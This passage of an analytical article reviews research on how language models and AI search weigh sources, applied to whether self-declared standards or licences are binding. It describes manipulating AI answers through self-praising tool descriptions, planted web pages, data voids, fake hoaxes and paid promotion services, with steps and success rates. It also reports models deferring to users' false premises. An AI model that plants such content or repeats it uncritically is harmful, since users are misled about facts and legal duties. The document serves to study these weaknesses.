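| Most effective and widely recommended | 4.51 | 6.13 |
| Most effective | 4.41 | 3.19 |
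| The model should use it whenever possible | 3.02 | 1.96 |
| Actively maintained | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Developed by Google | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| Trusted by over 100,000 users | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Professional tone | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Several edits combined, with a longer description and an example | 12.19 | 11.22 |

With the combined edit, GPT-4.1 correctly used the promoted tool in 75.6% of cases and the other tool in 6.2%, although the two worked identically. Tone had little effect, which fits what Wan and colleagues found about style.

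"Widely recommended" is a claim about adoption, which a self-declared standard might include. Adding it to "most effective" nearly doubled the effect on Qwen2.5-7B but hardly changed GPT-4.1's choices. GPT-4.1 responded modestly to claims about user numbers, but the size of the number made almost no difference, with 10,000 users working about as well as 10 million.

The team also compared the edits with each other on ten models. Self-praise worked on all of them, though to very different degrees. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, was the most easily swayed. When given a tool described as most effective and the plain copy, it correctly used the former in 87% of cases and never correctly used the copy. It also strongly favoured a tool whose description claimed that OpenAI trusted it, which is a milder version of forging an institutional source. Faghih and colleagues suggest that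 reasoning may amplify such preferences, but they say this needs further study. The test would be worth repeating on the much stronger reasoning models of late 2026.

These ratios probably exaggerate how much the models trusted the descriptions. The tools were identical, so the models had no better basis than the descriptions for choosing between them, and choosing the self-praising tool did the user no harm. A chatbot that wrongly tells a company to follow a licence does harm the company, and the chatbot may have good reasons to doubt the claim.

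The most effective single edit combined a claim with an instruction to use the tool, and the claim alone had a smaller effect. Self-declared standards often combine the two as well, with "the global standard" as the claim and "companies must comply" as the instruction.

Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording would solve the problem, since a description can always differ from what the tool does. They would rather give models separate information about how each tool has performed in use, perhaps through a trusted third party. For standards, the equivalent would be records kept by someone other than whoever wrote the document, such as the EU's Official Journal.

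### An invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up a condition called bixonimania, with symptoms such as sore eyes and pink eyelids. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers shared before peer review) about it. By April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "relatively rare", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether they might have it. Some users had asked about bixonimania by name, while others had only described discoloured eyelids. The magazine mentions no chatbot that spotted the hoax.

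In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions before the made-up disease. These better-known alternatives gave users some protection. Someone who asks about a licence by name doesn't have that protection, because the question already names the licence.

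The team had filled the preprints with clues. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", the university did not exist, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one paper stated that the whole thing was made up. The chatbots repeated the claims about the disease but missed the admission that it was fake, perhaps because they had received only part of the text. This does not fit a literal version of the view, because the chatbots did not believe what the document said about itself. But a model might also miss an honest disclaimer, such as "voluntary draft" at the bottom of a licence.

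Other researchers then cited the preprints in a peer-reviewed paper, which Osmanovic Thunström believes made the models more likely to treat the disease as real. Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026) reports that the journal, Cureus, later retracted that paper. The preprint server also took both preprints down. Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show how web text gets into training data, and removing a page may not be enough, because a model that learned a false claim in training can still repeat it.

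### An invented hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours Google's Gemini app, its AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) credits Claude with resisting the claim, but Gizmodo says Claude may just have been slower to pick up the page.

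Gizmodo later found that Google's summary no longer named Germain and reported that no prominent journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. When pressed, ChatGPT traced the claim to a single misleading or humorous source and linked to Germain's page. This response is close to how a model should handle a self-declared standard.

The fix seems to have been narrow. Germain had also published a page about invented traffic police who were supposedly famous for hula-hooping. When the host searched for them during an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google's AI Overview described them as real. Google and OpenAI had told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it.

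Self-declaration did not always work. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival page that ranked her first, but the AI tool she tested still named Germain. He thought his claim had an advantage because other pages repeated it, including his own BBC article, which said the claim was false. If he is right, critics who write about a dubious standard could make it look more established.

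On 15 May 2026 Google updated its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate its AI responses. Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, connects the change to Germain's test, though Google describes it as a clarification of rules it already enforced. Search specialists had noticed the problem by May 2025. PPC Land (2026) reports that a company could by then get AI Overviews to call it the best in its field by publishing an article, even on its own website, that ranked it first.

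The policy targets people who try to deceive users or manipulate search systems, so it may do little about six volunteers who sincerely believe their licence is the global standard.

### A false claim to belong to an organisation

A US criminal case comes closer to the question of professional standing. The FBI alleges that an Oregon man posed as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, and that he and an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports that some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up. According to court documents, search engines and AI "occasionally" identified him as a real 49ers player because of his social media posts. Fortune (2026) reports that the league and the team told investigators he had never worked for either.

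Whether someone plays for the 49ers depends on the team, just as official recognition depends on a public authority or standards body. To catch the false claim, a model would have had to notice that the man was missing from the team's records. A model may never find a page that contradicts such a claim, because teams do not publish lists of people who have never played for them, and regulators do not list every private licence that isn't law.

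The man also appears to have posted a screenshot of a Google AI Overview that described him as a 49ers wide receiver. A certificate seller could likewise present a chatbot's answer as independent proof that the certificate is recognised, when the chatbot had only repeated the seller's website.

### When the user already believes the document is binding

A false status claim can also come from the user. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That’s a Problem!*, tested six widely used models on cases where information from the user conflicted with a database. The models tended to favour the user's version even when it was wrong. The researchers call this "authority bias", referring to the authority of the user rather than that of a source's publisher.

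Suppose a manager writes, "Our company has to comply with the Open Training Consent Licence. What records should we keep?" The manager is assuming that the licence is legally binding. The website of the group behind the licence will have a detailed list of records, and a model that repeats the list in effect confirms that the company must keep them. To give a good answer, the model would have to question the manager's assumption, even though the manager didn't ask about it.

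The same bias could lead a model to understate a licence's force. A developer might say that open-source licences are not enforceable and ask whether it is safe to remove the authors' names from free code. A model that agreed would be wrong about licences like the one in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*.

Li and colleagues also developed a remedy that finds conflicting sentences, assesses the credibility of the passages they come from, and adjusts the query to help the model detect the false text. It reduced the bias in their tests, but it depends on finding a conflict. There is none if the manager believes the licence is binding and every retrieved page comes from the group that wrote it.

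### From facts and tools to legal standing

None of these experiments asked a model whether a standard or licence was binding, recognised or widely used. The finding about relevance probably applies best to those questions. It held even when the model also had an opposing passage, which supports this view over one that blames the search alone. The invented disease and the hot-dog title fit both views, because hardly anyone else had written about either.

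The tool experiments are most relevant when a user is choosing between similar products. If a company asks "Which AI ethics certificate should we get?", a model may have little to compare except the sellers' descriptions of themselves. Germain mentions a study of searches for the best product or service in a category, in which about 44% of the time ChatGPT cited an article by a company that ranked itself first. He was recalling the figure in an interview, so it is only a rough guide. Certificate sellers have the same reason to publish such articles.

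The comparison is weakest for claims about legal force. A model has no background knowledge about which journalists can eat the most hot dogs, so it has little to check a page on the subject against. It has plenty about law, which should make it less likely to accept that a licence is binding than that it is popular or well regarded. If so, "widely adopted" and "leading standard" are the claims it is most likely to repeat from a group's website without challenge.

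## The view that models already rank sources sensibly

The opposing view is that models can usually tell a regulator from a hobbyist. They were trained on text in which people trust statutes, official registers and established newspapers more than anonymous posts, so they should have learned roughly the same ranking. On this view, a model that repeats the phrase "the global standard for AI training consent" hasn't considered who published it, and getting the model to do so would fix most of the problem.

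The tests in the previous section gave models little chance to show that they can rank sources sensibly, because Wan and colleagues hid the web addresses and Faghih and colleagues offered each model two copies of the same tool. A fairer test has to include the source of each claim.

### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster and colleagues ran such a test in January 2026. They made up both the facts and the sources, so a model could not rely on what it already knew about either. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset and made 7,440 pairs of tables that differed in one detail. In one pair, a small business owner called Sarah Kim was born on 15 October 1986 according to one table and on 14 August 1987 according to the other.

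The researchers attributed each table to a government agency (such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), a newspaper, a named person or a social media user (such as @GrantedMortal7505). They asked the model to choose between the two dates and recorded the probability it gave each. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All are far weaker than the chatbots of late 2026.

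For each pair of tables, the source preference is

SP = P(A | sources shown) − P(A | sources hidden),

where A is the answer that the first source supports. Subtracting the second term removes any leaning towards that answer that had nothing to do with the source.

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 55% when it sees the tables without sources. The researchers then attribute the table with that date to the civil registry and the other to the social media user, and the probability rises to 75%. The source preference is 20 percentage points towards the registry. To cancel out position effects, the researchers also ran every comparison with the tables in the opposite order. If the second run gives 16 points, the average is 18. The average over the whole dataset is the model's preference between the two types of source.

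All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having none. The combined ranking put government first, then newspapers, then people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both people and social media users. The combined ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions, even in a version that no longer mentioned sources.

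The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models were not just responding to big numbers.

This ranking would help with the invented Open Training Consent Licence if a search returned a copyright office's page stating that no law requires the licence. These models would probably have given that page more weight than a post by one of the licence's six authors. But the test included no private standards bodies, companies or campaign groups, so it doesn't show where the group's own website would rank.

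The models were much worse at recognising when they could not answer. In another version, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", which was the sensible choice when two equally plausible tables had no sources. Eight of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 10%, and the highest average was 59%, for Qwen2.5-32B. Showing the sources made little difference for most models.

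This matters for self-declared standards because a search may find nothing from any public authority, in which case the honest answer is that recognition is unconfirmed. A chatbot may do better than these models did because it can reason first and explain what is missing, neither of which the test allowed.

### When a claim appears twice

The preference for government sources was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways:

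- Two users made the claim in separate tables. The models' preferences shifted by 34 points on average, and all 13 sided with the users.
- The same two users appeared together above a single table. The shift was only 6 points, and the models still sided with the government.
- One user's table appeared twice. The shift was 30 points, and all 13 models sided with the user, although nobody new had supported the claim.

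How often the text appeared mattered far more than how many people were behind it. Copies of a licence group's press release could have the same effect in search results. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning, tried on one small model, was more successful.

Some newer models pay more attention to whether reports are independent. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models made-up disputes with information about where each report came from. Whether the evidence was independent changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but the effect on three 27-billion-parameter Qwen models was below 9 points. In a web search, a model would first have to work out which pages had copied others.

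### Web domains and famous names

The AuthorityBench tests that Yao and colleagues published in March 2026 used real sources. In the web domain test, a model scored ten domains at a time, one from each PageRank level (0 to 9). The researchers then compared the model's ranking with the PageRank ranking using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

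A second test checked the models' scores for 22,000 basketball players, films and songs against the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page about each one. The table gives the rank correlations when the models scored ten items at once.

| Model | Domains, names only | Domains, with page text | Basketball players | Films | Songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
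| Qwen3-14B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Even these small models could rank domains roughly correctly from their names alone. In the same paper, using such scores to choose documents improved the models' answers. All five did worst on songs, which have far fewer Wikipedia pages than the players or films. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained less about songs. Training data would contain even less about a licence published last spring, so models would find it even harder to judge.

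According to the paper's abstract, page text "consistently" worsens judgement, but the full results are mixed. When Qwen3-32B scored two domains with similar PageRank, adding text raised its accuracy from 36% to 75%. The 36% is probably so low because many pairs received tied scores. When the two domains' PageRanks were far apart, adding text lowered accuracy from 99% to 95%. Text seems to help when the names reveal little about the sources, and to distract the model when the names are enough to judge by. If so, a model comparing a national standards body with six volunteers should look at who they are before reading their pages, while one comparing two unknown certificate sellers would need the text.

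The models also departed from PageRank in some sensible ways. Domains ending in .gov had an average PageRank of 5.7, but Qwen3-14B gave them an average score of 9.0. Yao and colleagues think the higher scores are justified, because only government bodies can register these domains and a local authority's website may attract few links. For example, Qwen3-32B gave the education department of Xinjiang, in China, a 9 although its PageRank was 2.

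The same model gave the Chinese discussion forum Tieba a 6, although the site's PageRank was 0. Models that scored domains one at a time generally overestimated those with low PageRank. A new licence's website would usually have a low PageRank.

Unlike PageRank, models also take some account of the subject. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve fairly small models on equivalent papers under different journal names. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. If models treat regulators similarly, they might rank a data protection regulator highly on privacy certificates but not on toy safety.

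### Ratings of news outlets

Much of the research on real publishers is about news, because organisations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check already rate outlets. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared those ratings with the judgements of Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, and found that the models associated credibility with particular linguistic features. If the same is true of other publishers, a private group could gain some credibility by copying the vocabulary of a standards body.

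*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) extends the work to models that handle images as well as text, and finds that these models also judge the credibility of news brands. It covers only eight outlets, and notes that the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings it used are contested.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models also act on such views. They asked 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that one of 132 news sites had given an answer, either correct or wrong by a factor of up to three, and recorded how far the model changed its own answer.

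When asked to rate outlets, the models gave scores that had a correlation of 0.41 with a composite of expert ratings, so they had some information about the outlets' reliability. But when they weren't asked for ratings, the amount they changed their answers had a correlation of only 0.03 with an outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were no better at using reliability, although they were better at accepting claims that brought their answers closer to the truth.

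Asking a model to rate the outlet first raised the correlation between the changes and the outlet's reliability to 0.09. The changes then had a correlation of 0.46 with the model's own ratings. The request helped, but the models still applied their ratings loosely, and those ratings were only moderately accurate.

These results look much worse for the view than those of Schuster and colleagues. One explanation is that models separate broad kinds of source, such as governments and individuals, more easily than good and bad examples of one kind. Ashkinaze and colleagues used only news sites. Another possible reason is that their models already had an answer of their own, while nobody could know Sarah Kim's birthday. If the first explanation is right, a model might distinguish a parliament from a licence group quite well but struggle to tell a respected certification body from a company that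 sells worthless certificates.

### Knowing which source is better without using it

Schuster and colleagues also found a gap between stated and actual preferences. They asked the 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting tables. They tested 15 contrasts, such as government against newspapers or older against younger people, for a total of 195 comparisons. When asked directly, the model expressed the same preference more strongly in 139 comparisons and reversed a significant preference in 38.

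Many of these reversals brought an unusual model into line with the rest. For example, two models had sided with younger people over older ones when choosing between tables, but named the older people when asked who was more credible. This fits the idea that asking about sources brings out a shared ranking. But that ranking could still be wrong, and for a trait such as age there may be no correct ranking.

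The strongest evidence comes from newer models. In another part of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed each model two sources that disagreed, with a record of how often each source had been right. They then swapped the records and changed nothing else. A model that relied entirely on the records would always switch to the other source, giving an effect of 100 points.

| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
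|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Models that could almost perfectly identify the better source ranged from relying on that ranking completely to not using it at all. Low reliance is not always a mistake, since the dispute had no correct answer and other evidence could reasonably count. Still, ignoring the records altogether would be hard to defend.

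Zhang and colleagues also tried to change this behaviour in three Qwen models. Restating the facts made the two larger models rely more on the track records. Giving them an explicit principle for weighing evidence added 39 and 47 points, compared with an organised list of the evidence alone. The smallest model did not respond comparably. These are large effects for a change of instructions, and they support the claim that models have the ability but often don't use it. However, the researchers supplied the track records, and a group's own website is unlikely to list the times its claims turned out to be false.

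In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models claims with impossible statistics, such as a far too precise estimate of customer retention from a sample of 2,400. When asked to review this claim on its own, the models identified the flaw in at least 95% of cases. But when such a claim appeared in a workplace chat with three other sources, the impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did.

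A checklist of the exact flaws to look for made Claude Opus 4.5 rely less on the impossible statistics but also less on valid ones, which Pradhan and Goley call blanket scepticism. GPT-5.4 was somewhat more selective than that term suggests. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the source in question), its reliance fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and by 0.04 for valid ones. For status claims, the danger is that a model told to distrust official-sounding documents would also dismiss a harmonised standard or an enforceable licence.

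### Source preferences in live searches

Models act on source names when they choose between search results, although their choices are not always sensible. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web to answer 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. Among results that met the same requirements, every model favoured some websites and avoided others.

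They then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the model selected exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a site the model tended to avoid, the typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. Putting a favoured site's name on the same item also made models more likely to select it.

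These models did distinguish between sources, but a site's reputation sometimes outweighed the facts about the item. In the same way, a model might prefer a famous publisher's summary of a standard to the official notice that establishes its legal effect. Supplying missing information about the items reduced the tested models' preference for reputable sites, as did a prompt that warned against preconceptions. In a news task, Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any particular outlet, but this did little to reduce the models' preferences and sometimes strengthened them.

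### An official-sounding name

The main objection is that models may be ranking names and labels, which anyone can copy. Schuster and colleagues tested models with invented government agencies, whose names combined templates written by a language model, such as "Civil Registry of", with fictional places. In a separate check, the 13 models assigned 98% to 100% of the invented source names to the intended type. They treated a source as a government body based on its name alone, and gave its claims more weight.

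A private body called the "International Registry for AI Training Consent" might therefore earn some of the same trust. This is an inference, because the researchers did not test private bodies with official-sounding names. The models' behaviour was also reasonable in the test, where nothing suggested that the civil registry was fake. On the web, a model could look at the domain, read the "about" page or search for the body elsewhere, but it is unclear whether it would do so without being told to.

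Older models did respond to labels they could not check. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B retrieved passages, each labelled as written by a human or by a language model, and asked them to answer questions from the passages and cite the right ones. In one comparison, people had written every passage and only the labels changed. When the passage containing the answer was labelled "human" and the others "language model", 57% of Llama 3's citations were correct. With the labels swapped, 46% were. GPT-4's accuracy changed less, from 69% to 66%.

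The labels in that experiment concerned authorship, which is a weaker cue than government status, and the models tested are now very old. But the result shows that a line of unverified text beside a passage can change whether a model cites the passage, and a website could easily add "official registry" to its page titles.

Khan and colleagues found a related weakness. Models usually treated a publisher's name and its web addresses similarly when they looked alike, but could treat them differently when they did not. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. The researchers warn that someone could exploit this reliance on appearance by imitating a trusted brand.

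A .gov address is much harder to fake than a name, so the high scores that models gave to these domains are more reassuring than their trust in an invented registry. But the domain only helps with some sources. ASTM International, whose toy standard is mandatory in the US, uses a .org address, which anyone who sells certificates can also get.

Even a model that identified every publisher correctly could get a document's legal standing wrong. PageRank measures how prominent a website is, and the number of Wikipedia editions measures how widely known something is, but neither measures legal standing. A model that judged documents by their publishers' prominence would overstate the standing of EN 18286, because BSI, a prominent standards body, announced its legal effect too early. It would also understate the standing of the licence in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, which courts can enforce even though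 the volunteers who used it had no official role.

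## The view that the fault lies in what the search finds

A model can only rank the sources it has. If every page about the invented Open Training Consent Licence comes from the six people who wrote it, the model has no page from a regulator or newspaper to prefer, however well it understands source authority. On the third view, this is the main reason models overstate the standing of self-declared documents, and a careful person reading the same pages could make the same mistake.

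If this view is right, models should do much better once independent pages exist, and should do worst on new documents with unusual names.

### Why a new name leads back to its authors

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in May 2018. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, apply it both to searches that find little or nothing and to those that find "deeply problematic" material. Most voids do no harm until something sends people to search for them. Golebiewski and boyd describe five kinds:

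- After a sudden news event, people search before anyone has published reliable information.
- Someone coins a new term and publishes the only pages that use it.
- Reliable publishers stop using an old term, but people still search for it.
- Two names for the same thing lead to different sets of pages.
- A question contains a loaded or false premise that reliable sources have never addressed in those words.

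Legal and technical documents can fall into any of these. For instance, when a new regulation passes, companies selling compliance services may publish the first explanations of it. A manager who asks how to comply with a licence that binds nobody is searching on a false premise.

A newly named standard is a coined term. boyd notes in a follow-up essay, Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, that new brands tend to look for a unique web address and search term that they can "squat on". People who write standards have the same reason to pick a distinctive name, so they can create a data void without meaning to deceive anyone. On the day the six volunteers publish their licence, their page may be the only one that contains its name. The next few pages will probably come from their press release and the two start-ups that display the seal.

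Few people have a reason to publish a correction. Regulators do not list every private licence, and law firms write about duties their clients might have. A lawyer who comes across the licence and sees that it has no general legal force will probably not write about it.

However, the lack of independent pages is also evidence. Let B mean that a law makes the document compulsory, and S that a thorough search finds only its promoters' pages. By Bayes' rule,

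odds of B after S = odds of B before S × P(S | B) / P(S | not B).

A compulsory standard normally leaves traces, such as the law itself and official guidance. Suppose, for illustration, that a search would find only promoters' pages for 2% of compulsory standards and 80% of others. Finding only such pages would then divide the odds that the standard is compulsory by 40. A careful reader would still know little about the licence, but would have good reason to doubt that every AI company must obey it.

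Silence is much weaker evidence on other questions. Copyright owners can enforce many licences that no court or journalist has mentioned, and companies can follow a standard without announcing it. A model that treats silence as proof that a licence is worthless could undervalue it.

### One planted page

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, created data voids on the live web. They made up 56 claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, and published a single page about each. About 25 days later, they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims. For example, they asked what "algorithmic sanctuary zones" in smart offices were, a phrase they had invented. They asked about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers.

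Before publishing the pages, the team asked ChatGPT about 23 of the claims. It denied 17 and related the other six to existing ideas. So without a planted page to find, ChatGPT mostly rejected claims it had no evidence for. This is good support for the view, because the later answers came after the pages were published.

Planted content, or a link to it, appeared in 31% of the answers. It never appeared when the page was on a new site that search engines had to find for themselves, and excluding those cases raises the figure to 42.3%. Gemini's answers included the planted material 78% of the time when it was on an established site and 14% when it was on a newer one, while ChatGPT's rates were 38% and 43%.

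The researchers also varied whether the pages had features that are supposed to attract AI search. The features made no detectable difference, and they could rule out an effect as large as a doubling of the odds. Where a page was published therefore mattered far more than how it was written, which fits this view better than the view that models are misled by a document's wording. But most of these pages had little competition, and wording may matter more when a model has to choose between pages that disagree, as in the tests by Wan and colleagues.

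Of the 149 answers that used planted content, only 26.8% warned the user about it or expressed any doubt. The table breaks the results down by the tone of the question.

| Tone of question | Planted content or link appeared | Answers using the content that carried a warning | All answers that used the content without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31% | 16% | 25% |
| Excited | 34% | 25% | 24% |
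| Sceptical | 28% | 41% | 15% |
| All | 31% | 27% | 22% |

A sceptical tone hardly changed how often the content appeared, and the small drop could be due to chance. It did make warnings more common, but most answers that used the content still had none. ChatGPT added a warning to 54% of these answers and Gemini to 29%. Neutral questions produced the fewest warnings, and "Do AI companies have to obey this licence?" is a neutral question.

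The planted page's content appeared in 39% of answers to questions that borrowed more of its vocabulary, compared with 31% for the plain neutral questions. This could affect a manager who has just read a leaflet from the group behind a licence and repeats the leaflet's wording in a question to a chatbot.

Several of the invented names sound like legal documents. The pages on "Post-Employment Industry Participation Covenants" and a "Procedural Risk Acknowledgment Protocol", made-up names for non-compete clauses and informed consent, each appeared in six of nine answers. The page on "Freedom of Medical Movement Rules", which concerned rights over health data, appeared in only one. These names referred to real practices, so a model that explained them was not wholly wrong. The researchers did not record whether any answer called the documents binding.

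Answers on legal topics were more likely than average to include a warning, which fits the earlier suggestion that models are harder to fool about law. But the sample is small, and the free models tested are weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### Ten invented topics on public platforms

A group with no website of its own can post on a site open to anyone. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, first looked at which websites AI search platforms cite. In March 2026 they put 120 questions to ten platforms, four used mainly in English and six in Chinese. On average, eight of each platform's ten most-cited websites let ordinary users publish.

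They then made up ten harmless topics, including a toy, a bookstore and a television show, and published three posts about each. For seven days they asked every platform three questions a day about each topic. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated one of its invented details. Nine of the ten topics reached at least one platform, and the most successful reached eight. The tenth, a scented storage box, reached none, apparently because the platforms misread its name. DeepSeek cited none of the posts, while Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited posts on the most topics.

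In those tests, platforms repeated invented details almost as often as they cited the posts. A separate experiment found a much wider gap between the two rates. It used a fictional "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which a fictional institute had supposedly shown to reduce damage from bubbles in spacecraft fuel tanks. The table covers each platform's answers only from the day it first cited a post, so it leaves out the time the platform took to find one.

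| Platform | Answers | Cited a planted post | Repeated an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |
| All eight | 205 | 63% | 32% |

DeepSeek and Qwen are missing from the table because they never cited the posts on this topic. Perplexity cited them in more than a third of its answers without repeating any of their distinctive claims, so counting citations would exaggerate how often models accept what a group writes about its own standard. The last column is also an imperfect measure of endorsement, because an answer can repeat a detail while doubting it.

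The same experiment included a topic that people had already written about at length, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Once a platform had begun to cite the planted posts on this topic, only 19% of answers cited them and 4% repeated their details. These low rates fit the view if existing pages crowd out new ones. But the rates were also low for an invented keyboard with no earlier coverage, at 36% and 5%. The questions about it asked for product recommendations, so real keyboards may have competed with it. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics differed in several ways, so they cannot single out earlier coverage as the cause.

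The researchers deleted their posts after eleven days, but some platforms were still citing them when the test ended four days later. A model might likewise cite a licence or certificate shortly after its authors withdraw it.

Commercial services offer to get clients mentioned in AI answers. Liu and colleagues paid one $14 to promote a made-up research topic, and Doubao was repeating details from the service's posts within about an hour of their delivery. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

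Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, estimated how common pages written for AI search have become. They ran a detector on 10,095 pages that Google Search and a Gemini search system had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 8.9% of the pages, and 16.4% of those with a 2026 modification date. Chu and colleagues call these figures estimates because the detector makes mistakes and nobody can confirm from a live page why its owner wrote it that way. If they are roughly right, a new standard's website may well have been written for AI search.

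### A vetted collection compared with the open web

If poor search results cause the errors, giving the model better pages should help. Einarsson and colleagues had two versions of the Icelandic service described in the opening section answer the same 287 questions about the EU. One version searched the open web, and the other could use only about 670 articles that experts had written and editors had approved between 2011 and 2013.

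Reviewers judged that the web version addressed the question in 91.5% of their evaluations, compared with 48.5% for the vetted collection. But they flagged a source in 35% of the web version's answers, compared with 6% of the vetted collection's. The two rates measure different things, because reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant but a vetted article only as out of date. They show that experts often objected to the web sources, but not how much more trustworthy the vetted articles were.

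When the vetted collection had nothing on a topic, the model's answer usually disclosed this. In 87% of the evaluations where this version failed to address the question, the answer told the user that the material was insufficient. Similar wording appeared in only about 1% of all web answers. The versions had different instructions, which may explain part of the gap. But a data void on the open web is seldom completely empty. Once a promoter's page fills it, the model has material for an answer and no obvious reason to report finding nothing.

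When the vetted version could answer, reviewers considered 87% of its answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% for the web version. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the two versions answered different sets of questions.

A few of the web version's failures involved the status of legal texts. One question was based on the false premise that Iceland had adopted a draft constitution from 2011. Another was based on the premise that a regulation was still to come, although Iceland had implemented it in 2022. Reviewers judged that neither answer properly addressed the question. These are isolated cases, but they show that a false premise about a document's status can lead to a poor answer even when the document is public.

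For the invented licence, the equivalent of the vetted collection would be a set of statutes, court decisions and official registers. A model that searched only these sources could accurately report that it had found no law requiring AI companies to comply. It might also miss a privately written licence that courts would enforce but had not yet considered. The coverage problem would then lead the model to understate the licence's legal force.

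Telling the model to use better sources did not work as well as giving it better pages. When the web version's instructions included a list of trusted websites, 21% of its citations came from those sites, compared with 12% without the list.

Small technical changes may have mattered more. In the main study, the web version never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In a separate run with the same questions and search tool, RÚV received 50 citations, whether or not the instructions contained the list. The runs took place a few days apart and recorded citations differently. The result of a single test of how a chatbot treats a standard may therefore depend partly on which pages the chatbot used that day.

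### Different answers from similar pages

Search cannot be the whole cause, because models respond differently even when researchers give them identical false pages. Answers also differed between platforms in the Cactus Gravity Protocol test, where Doubao repeated invented details in 66% of its answers after first citing the posts, while Perplexity never did. Part of that difference could come from search, since each platform runs its own and may pass different extracts to its model.

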